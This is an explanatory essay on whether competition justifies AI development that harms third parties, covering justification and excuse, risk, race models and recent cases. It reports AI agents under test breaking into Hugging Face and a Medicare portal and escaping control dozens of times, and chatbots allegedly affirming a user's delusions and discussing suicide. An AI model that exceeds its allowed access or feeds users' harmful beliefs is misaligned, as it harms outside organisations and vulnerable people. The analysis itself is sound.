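# Whether competitive pressure can justify AI development that harms third parties

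## What is being argued, and what would count as a justification?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often defend their work by saying that AI may cure diseases and make expertise cheap, and that if one company held back, a less careful one would go ahead. Critics reply that these companies put competition and profit ahead of the people who bear the harm and never agreed to it. The dispute is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Part of the dispute is factual, such as what rivals would do if one company held back. The rest is about whether such facts could make it ethically permissible to harm someone.

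Suppose a frontier developer has finished a model, and its testers find that a persistent user can get the model to help break into other people's computers. Six more weeks of work on safeguards would fix most of the problem, but a rival will have a comparable model in about that time. If the developer waits instead of releasing now, it will lose its lead and perhaps some customers and staff. Competitive pressure is this prospect of losing customers, money, staff or strategic position to a rival that takes less care. The people whose computers could be broken into have no part in the decision.

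The example is invented, but delays of this length do occur. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first main stage of training) from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve the protection of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

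### Third parties and losing rivals

A third party is someone who bears a harm or risk from AI development without being a developer, investor or customer who agreed to it. Examples include the owner of a computer system that an attacker breaks into with a model's help, a woman whose face someone puts into a fabricated sexual image, a household that lives with the noise of a new data centre, and a translator whose clients switch to a chatbot. People not yet born are also third parties, since they cannot agree to the harm or risk.

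Whether someone counts as a third party depends on the harm. If the translator pays for a chatbot, she is a customer when it makes mistakes in her own work. But she is still a third party to the loss of her clients, because she didn't agree to that by subscribing.

Economists use a wider term, externality, for any effect of a transaction on people outside it. A data centre company pays for its electricity and charges its customers for computing power, but neither price includes the sleep its neighbours lose to the noise. Externalities can also be good. If AI speeds up the search for a cure, patients who never bought an AI product will benefit, and the developers' case relies heavily on benefits of this kind.

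The rival that loses customers also suffers a loss it did not agree to, yet most people see no wrong in that. John Stuart Mill explained why in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination profits from other people's wasted effort, but Mill held that mankind is better off if this does not deter people from pursuing their aims. Society therefore grants "disappointed competitors" no legal or moral right to protection from such losses, and steps in only against fraud, treachery and force. A company that loses business to a better model is in this position, so its loss is not the kind of harm at issue.

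Mill did not extend the same licence to everything a seller does. He wrote that trade is "a social act" because it affects other people's interests, so society in principle has jurisdiction over a trader's conduct. He defended free trade because it yields cheap and good products, and he kept this argument separate from the principle of individual liberty. He also accepted that the law may make employers take sanitary precautions and protect workers in dangerous occupations.

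Displaced workers are the hard case. A defender of AI development can argue that Mill's example of an overcrowded profession covers a translator who loses work to a better translator, and that losing it to a cheaper machine is no different. Critics may answer that she never entered a competition with a software company, that the company may have trained its model on her translations, and that if the whole occupation disappears, she has no jobs in it left to compete for.

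### Justification, excuse and mitigation

Suppose the developer releases the model at once and an attacker uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer could admit releasing the model but argue that doing so was right, or at least permissible. In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin (1956) calls this kind of defence a justification. A justification is a reason that makes a harmful act permissible, while an excuse is a reason to blame the agent less for an act that remains wrong.

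The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, illustrates the difference between a justification and an excuse with answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" Someone who hit a man to stop him from strangling her offers a justification. Someone who lost his temper after an afternoon of provocation offers an excuse. He should not have done it, but his reaction was understandable. Gardner adds a third category, the mitigating factor, which is a reason to reduce the punishment after a conviction.

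The developer would be attempting a justification if it argued that an early release left people safer than a delay would have. If its chief executive said that the board would have dismissed anyone who waited, he would be offering an excuse. Proof that the company warned hospitals on the day it learned of the attack, and paid for the repairs, would be mitigation.

Some cases are hard to classify as justified or merely excused. Gardner describes a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly in an emergency, or only understandably under pressure. Legal systems may differ on this, and the answer may depend on details such as his speed. Developers who say they must hurry to prevent something worse are in much the same position.

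Whether competition counts as a justification or only an excuse has practical consequences. In criminal law, a person may defend himself against an attacker who has only an excuse, such as insanity, because the attack is still unlawful. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* notes that he has no such right against a justified attack. Similarly, if competition justifies the early release, the hospital's complaint is against the situation that made the release necessary. If competition only excuses it, the developer did wrong, and others have reason to stop it from doing the same again, even if they judge the executives gently.

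H. L. A. Hart, another philosopher of law, held that excuses show that a person had special difficulty in complying with the law, as lecture notes from Pomona College explain. Competitive pressure on its own is a difficulty of this sort, because it is a fact about the developer's position. To justify its conduct, the developer has to add a claim about other people, usually that they would fare no better if the developer waited.

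Philosophers disagree about how sharp the line between justification and excuse is. On the standard view, which Bruno (2022) criticizes in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, an agent is fully excused when the act was wrong but the agent is not at all to blame. In his example, gangsters threaten to beat a grocer, Dudley, unless he dismisses a good employee, Ralph, and hires one of their relatives. Dudley gives in, and Ralph loses his livelihood though he has done nothing wrong. A terrible enough threat would seem to justify dismissing Ralph, while a slight one would leave Dudley to blame. The standard view therefore needs a range of threats in between that free Dudley of all blame even though the dismissal is still wrong. Bruno doubts that duress works this way and argues that it can directly affect what a person is permitted to do.

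Mistaken beliefs raise a related problem. Suppose the developer hurried because it had good evidence that its rival was six weeks behind, but the rival had actually stopped work. Marcia Baron's *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) asks whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse, and traces the disagreement partly to whether justification applies mainly to agents or to actions. This matters for AI because the developers' case depends on predictions about what rivals will do.

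### Doing harm and imposing a risk

On the day of release nobody has been harmed yet, but the developer has imposed a risk, meaning it has exposed people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that an early release carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would shut down 100 hospitals, and that six weeks of work would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The work would reduce the expected number of hospitals shut down from 2 to 0.5. But there is a 98 per cent chance that the early release would shut down none, and the developer could then say that its critics had worried about nothing.

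Was the release wrong in those 98 cases? Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls risks that never turn into harm "pure risks" and examines the popular answer that imposing them is wrong, unless something outweighs it, because risk is itself harmful. On one version of this answer, exposure in itself makes a person worse off, because it frustrates her preferences or sets back her interest in autonomy, so the hospitals have a complaint even if no attack ever comes. On the other, exposure is harmful only when it has bad consequences for her, so the hospitals have a complaint only if living under the risk has bad consequences for them, such as having to spend money on extra defences.

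Nobody in the dispute can demand zero risk, since even driving to work endangers strangers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that we can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. The disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable and who may decide on behalf of the people exposed to it.

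An attacker who misuses a model makes his own choice, so the developer may say that it enabled the harm but did not do it. The developer cannot make that defense when AI agents attack systems that nobody told them to attack, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

### The two arguments

Amodei has given one of the fullest statements of the developers' case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Not building it, in his view, would deprive humanity of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In numbered form the argument runs:

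1. AI will bring large benefits.
2. Others will build it in any case.
3. A developer that holds back loses its influence over how AI develops, and spares nobody the harm.
4. If going ahead brings large benefits and holding back would spare nobody, then going ahead is permissible.
5. So going ahead is permissible.

Developers seldom state the fourth step. Without it the conclusion does not follow, because the first three steps are claims about what will happen and the conclusion is about what a developer is permitted to do.

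"Going ahead" is also ambiguous. It can mean working on frontier AI at all, or releasing this model today rather than in six weeks. Someone could accept the argument for working on frontier AI but reject it for the early release. Amodei himself allows for this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the question was never only whether to build AI but also how.

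The critics come from several directions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, reports. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, argues that incentives sometimes overwhelm moral constraints and that companies intent on profit tend to cause collateral damage. It says that it does not know enough to judge whether rapid development is right or wrong. A critic who is ready to give a verdict could argue as follows:

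1. Frontier AI development harms third parties or exposes them to serious risk.
2. They have not agreed to this.
3. Harming people, or exposing them to serious risk, without their agreement is wrong unless there is a justification for it.
4. Fear of losing to a rival and hope of profit explain why developers go ahead, but do not justify it.
5. So going ahead is wrong, even if the pressure partly excuses it.

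A critic can accept that AI will bring large benefits, and even that others will build it, but still hold that neither fact makes it permissible to harm someone without their consent. Other critics dispute the facts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable and blames a race for market share and investors' money.

The two sides agree on more than the lists show. Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claims that competitive pressure alone makes harm permissible. Amodei warns that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks. Altman has said that competitive pressure must not push AI's capabilities ahead of the industry's ability to understand and control them, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

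### Three appeals to competition

Developers and their defenders appeal to competition in three ways, often in the same breath, and each needs different evidence.

**"Someone else would do it."** The replaceability claim is that if this developer held back, another would go ahead, so holding back would spare nobody. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads an earlier essay by Amodei as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. To support the claim, a developer would have to show that a rival would release a model with the same dangerous abilities, soon enough for the same people to suffer as much, and that two such models do no more damage than one. In other words, the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available from other models and tools, would have to be close to nothing. In the opening example the rival is six weeks behind,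 so the developer would have to account for any hospital that an attacker shuts down in the meantime. The argument also needs a moral premise, that an act is permissible if it makes no difference to its victims.

The **"better us than them"** argument is that the outcome depends on who builds AI, and that third parties will fare better if a careful company or a democratic country leads. This is a lesser-evil justification, on which a harmful act is permissible because every available alternative is substantially worse. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Business Today quotes, implies that a great deal depends on which country leads, but it doesn't explain why one winner would be better for outsiders than another.

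Anyone who makes this appeal has to say what the lead consists of and what it would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities an American lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. A company has to compare its rival's conduct with its own conduct in the race, which may be less careful than it would be without competitors. It must also take into account any acceleration that its entry causes among others.

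Anthropic's version relies more on setting an example than on finishing first. In its "race to the top", a company shows that careful development can be profitable, which leads competitors to follow. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company can do this from second place. On this version, the developer would have to show that competitors copy its precautions and that it needs to stay near the frontier for them to do so.

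"Someone else would do it" assumes that developers are interchangeable, while "better us than them" assumes that they differ. A developer that wants to use both can combine them only into the weaker claim that third parties would be no better off if it held back, and might be worse off.

**"We could not survive otherwise."** A developer may say that waiting would ruin it. Most accounts of competitive pressure point to a lesser threat. For example, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes companies as reluctant to limit their models "for fear of losing ground to competitors", which is less serious than bankruptcy. So the developer would first have to show that its survival was at stake and that it had no less harmful option, such as a release to a few trusted customers.

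A developer that says it must harm third parties to survive could be offering a justification or an excuse. To justify the harm, it must show that its survival is worth the harm to people outside the company. The natural model for an excuse is duress, which the encyclopedia entry *Excuse* describes as a threat of death or other serious harm unless the actor commits a specific criminal act. Dudley the grocer faced a threat like that. A rival that releases a good product threatens nobody with violence and demands no wrongdoing, so the developer would have to explain why the loss of a business should excuse harm as the threat of a beating might. It could reply that its survival matters because it keeps a careful company in the race. That reply returns to the "better us than them" argument, and the developer would have to prove that its presence leaves third parties better off.

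## Who has been harmed without agreeing to it?

The critics first claim that frontier AI development harms third parties who have not agreed to it. Seven cases that became public between 2024 and 2026 give examples of these third parties, including a company that AI agents attacked, a woman whose son killed her, and authors whose books a developer copied without permission. The cases also help test the critics' further claim that developers go ahead because they fear rivals and hope for profit. A link between a harm and competition counts here as established if a court has found it or the AI company has admitted it, as alleged if someone has claimed it in a lawsuit or official statement, and as absent if there is no specific evidence for it.

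### AI agents under test

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026).

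Neither Hugging Face nor those customers had any say in the test. Hugging Face is itself part of the AI industry, but it was harmed because OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, not because it lost business to a better product, which is the kind of loss Mill thought competitors must put up with.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. He called it "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The link to competition is therefore alleged. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That reply weakens the claim about OpenAI's culture more than it weakens a claim about competition, because companies racing one another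 may all lack time for the same precautions.

*Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a simpler explanation from some security researchers, that somebody misconfigured the test environment. Haste makes such errors more likely, but people also make them when they aren't rushed.

Hugging Face did not sue, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build new defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote.

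Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without the owners' permission. The harm it claims for itself is indirect, because it says it had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

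California is asking for injunctions, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

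If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing past activity for such incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A court could count the violations differently, and an injunction or the loss of profits could cost far more. But a $200,000 penalty would hardly deter a company afraid of losing its lead.

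In June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The direct harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, still had to investigate and repair a system it had never offered for testing.

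OpenAI's delay in telling anyone drew as much criticism as the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach occurred on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company first notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it, by emailing an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

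Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said that the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his further explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Neither explanation links the delay to competition. A link between competition and the breach itself is at most alleged, since California cites the Australian incidents in its complaint.

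Australia has received the apology and OpenAI's promise to notify those affected at once, even before it understands what happened. Kwon said the company had warned the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. The federal government is considering compulsory reporting and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible, but outsiders would then pay for part of the defence against developers' agents.

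Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age. Business Today reports that after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google both disclosed cases of unauthorised access during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic then searched its records for more cases, and its head of safeguards told the Sydney hearing that a review of "hundreds of millions of transcripts" had found no breach of an Australian government website. There is no specific evidence that a rival's schedule led to these incidents, so they can't be linked to competition.

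### Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Adam is a borderline case because he used the product himself. But he had started using it for schoolwork, and it is doubtful that a 16-year-old agrees to a risk like this by accepting terms of service. His parents are third parties in the strict sense, since they lost their son through a product they were not using.

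Of the seven cases, this one includes the most specific claim about a rival. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used, later in the year. According to the complaint, Altman moved the launch up to 13 May, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and personally overruled staff who asked for more time to look for dangerous behaviour.

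The claim of haste has some support. The lawyers quote OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before a release, as admitting that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* mentions a separate report that OpenAI put great pressure on its safety team to finish the tests quickly. The claim that OpenAI hurried because of Google's date has less support, so the link to competition is alleged.

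Even if Google's date did cause the haste, some of the lawyers' own allegations make it harder to show that the haste contributed to Adam's death. Adam died eleven months after the launch, so OpenAI had time to keep testing. The lawyers allege that the company loosened ChatGPT's rules on suicide in February 2025, nine months after Google's event. They also infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although people hold long conversations with it. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions in the single-question tests, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI tested it with longer exchanges. A few more weeks of single-question tests might therefore have missed the problem.

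The lawyers attribute these choices to a wish to keep users engaged and dominate the market. This claim is still about competition and profit, but it does not depend on what Altman knew about Google's plans.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames Adam's "misuse", points out that he broke its terms of service, and says that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

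OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed its restrictions on mental health topics a month later. The parents' lawyers call the controls superficial because they are optional and OpenAI does not verify users' ages. In January 2026 a judge coordinated the suit with twelve others in San Francisco, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the litigation was still at an early stage in August, when another judge approved the plaintiffs' leadership team.

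Another of the coordinated suits concerns a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". His estate has sued separately in federal court, alleging that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. Adams had no say in how OpenAI designed ChatGPT or what it told her son.

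A developer could argue that Soelberg made his own choice, as any attacker who misuses a model does, but that argument is weaker if ChatGPT helped create the beliefs he acted on. The courts will have to decide whether it did. Soelberg's estate alleges a link to competition only in general terms, accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety as it chases profits in the AI market. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the estate's suit to continue alongside the one for Adams, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

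The victims of a mass school shooting in British Columbia were not the users either. The province has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The alleged failure has no link to competition, because a company could make the same mistake however slowly it released its models.

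### Authors and their books

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, brought a class action accusing Anthropic of training its models on pirated copies of their books. None of them had any say in how their books were used. Consent also came up at the Australian hearings, where arts organisations objected to an opt-out rule, under which AI companies could use artists' work unless the artists told them not to. Such a rule would give artists a say only if they knew they had to object.

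In June 2025 a federal court in California held that Anthropic's use of digital copies of the plaintiffs' works was fair use, which needs no permission, but that the company had improperly used millions of pirated library copies. That September, as the case headed to trial over the pirated copies, the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Because Anthropic had already won on fair use, the settlement gives little support to the idea that authors have a right to refuse the training itself, or to be paid if a model later competes with their books.

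The case shows no link between the piracy and competition. Pirated copies save time as well as money, and time matters more in a race, but the court distinguished the books by where they came from. A company with no rivals would also have wanted good books and could have saved money by not buying them.

### Haste, the product and the rival

The allegation of haste is clearest in the Raine case, where the alleged cause is a rival's event on a known date. Bonta's claim about Hugging Face is broader and harder to test, since a culture of rapid development could come from rivals, investors or the company's own ambition. No one has established a link to competition in any of the seven cases. The best evidence would be internal messages about launch dates and testing, which plaintiffs usually obtain only in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. The lack of an established link is therefore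 only weak evidence against the critics.

The deaths had more to do with the product and how OpenAI ran it. If the plaintiffs are right, ChatGPT held long, agreeable conversations with people in crisis, and OpenAI failed to step in when it should have. More testing before the launch might have led to better safeguards. But a company with no competitors would still have a commercial reason to keep people talking, so the profit motive could have caused much of this harm on its own.

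The copying of books and OpenAI's delay in warning Australia could easily have happened without competition. It is harder to tell whether competition contributed to the break-ins. Any company that tests capable agents can make a mistake in the setup, but one without rivals could more easily wait until it had checked everything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had such break-ins, which could equally well be because both hurried too much or because the tests are hard to run safely.

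These cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample. They came to light because a company disclosed them or somebody sued, and Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Harms that nobody notices or can trace to a developer leave no such record. Having a legal claim that fits the harm also matters. The authors secured the only large payment in the seven cases, and could rely on copyright, which did not require them to prove that a model had caused someone to act.

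## Do competition and profit make developers less careful?

Single cases like the seven above can rarely show that competition caused a harm, because nobody can observe, for example, what would have happened in spring 2024 without Google's event. Researchers have therefore studied competition more generally by modeling races, paying volunteers to compete, and comparing firms that have many rivals with firms that have few.

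### Two developers and the people outside

Suppose two developers each have a finished model. Each can either hurry the release or take care and finish the safeguards first. The table gives each developer's gain and the harm to third parties in invented units.

| Developer A | Developer B | A's gain | B's gain | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes care | takes care | 3 | 3 | 1 |
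| hurries | takes care | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| takes care | hurries | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| hurries | hurries | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hurry or take care. If B takes care, A gets 5 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both took care. Neither can bring about that better outcome alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

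Third parties make no choice in this game, but here their interests happen to match the developers'. If the developers could make a binding agreement to take care, both developers would gain, and the harm to third parties would fall from 10 to 1.

Now suppose that when both hurry, each gets 4 instead of 2, perhaps because both start selling six weeks sooner and neither has to pay for the damage. Each still does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, but neither is trapped, because two hurried developers are now better off than two careful ones. The harm of 10 is an externality, and the developers have no reason to sign an agreement that would prevent it. Someone else has to make them pay for the harm or forbid the conduct.

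Even without a rival, a developer may profit from work that harms third parties. If it earns 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care, it will hurry for the profit. Critics who blame "competition and profit" are therefore making two claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the other.

Whether AI developers are trapped by competition or are shifting harm onto others depends on the type of harm. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too, so they have reason to regret a race towards it. A break-in at a hospital, by contrast, costs the developer little unless a court or its customers make it pay.

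### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut their precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams gets a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so any added safety slows it by an equal amount. The team with the highest score wins.

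After that only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases in which it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

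*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at total safety if this figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with μ, because when capability varies widely, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at μ = 2, which means the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

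| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities raises the danger because teams can see when cutting safety could change the result. If all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous even between two very capable teams. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks unless it is strong. In that case, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner of a large field is seldom weak. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

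In this model, profit can increase enmity (*e*). A developer whose investors lose their money when a rival wins has a much higher *e* than one that only wants diseases cured, which would not much mind if an equally careful rival cured them. With two teams and public capabilities, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 23 to 42 per cent.

The model assumes that safety always slows development and that the first team to finish gets everything. It also leaves out third parties, so a disaster is bad in the model only because the teams get nothing.

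### More rivals, and better information about them

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

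A year earlier, her co-author had reached nearly the opposite result about the number of players. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) let each player choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, while the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival therefore loses ground without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win.

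In this model, two is usually the worst number of competitors. The benefit of loosening the restrictions a little is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of competitors. This fraction is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The benefit falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field.

In Polborn's model, the only downside of safety for a developer is the lost advantage, while in the later model safety also uses up a limited budget. Both imply that a single developer would be more careful than two. Beyond two, the effect of adding another developer depends on the assumptions. Since frontier AI already has several developers, the models do not settle whether one more or one fewer would make it safer.

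Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, two states compete, and a number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.5, the stronger state wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 99 per cent if *m* is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is higher.

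When states in a race learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or that they are close and cut it drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger except in very decisive races, so races are usually safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. They point to the first atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

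AI developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they know fairly well who is close behind. This knowledge should calm them if they think a lead of a few weeks decides little, but make them hurry if they think it decides everything. Talk of a race that one side wins outright encourages the second belief.

### Racing at a loss

Some developers say that AI could kill everyone and keep building it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers an explanation in which these developers are both sincere and rational. Suppose that the first of two developers to deploy AGI wins 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the other gets nothing. Deployment by either carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000. The first to deploy can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and the other can expect −200. Both expect to lose, but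 going first is better by 80.

If each of them loses 10,000 in the catastrophe, the figures become −1,920 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 80. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whoever goes first, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that, above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

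Tan's argument holds only if the rival will deploy no matter what the other developer does. If the rival would wait, a developer that also waits gets 0, far better than −120. Tan accepts that an earlier study, which modelled the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint could be stable.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out when restraint would be stable. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its AI, and *q* the probability that it does. A player who breaks a mutual pause has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

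Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Each needs assurance that the other is holding back, and once it has that, it has no reason to cheat. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer has no self-interested reason to hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

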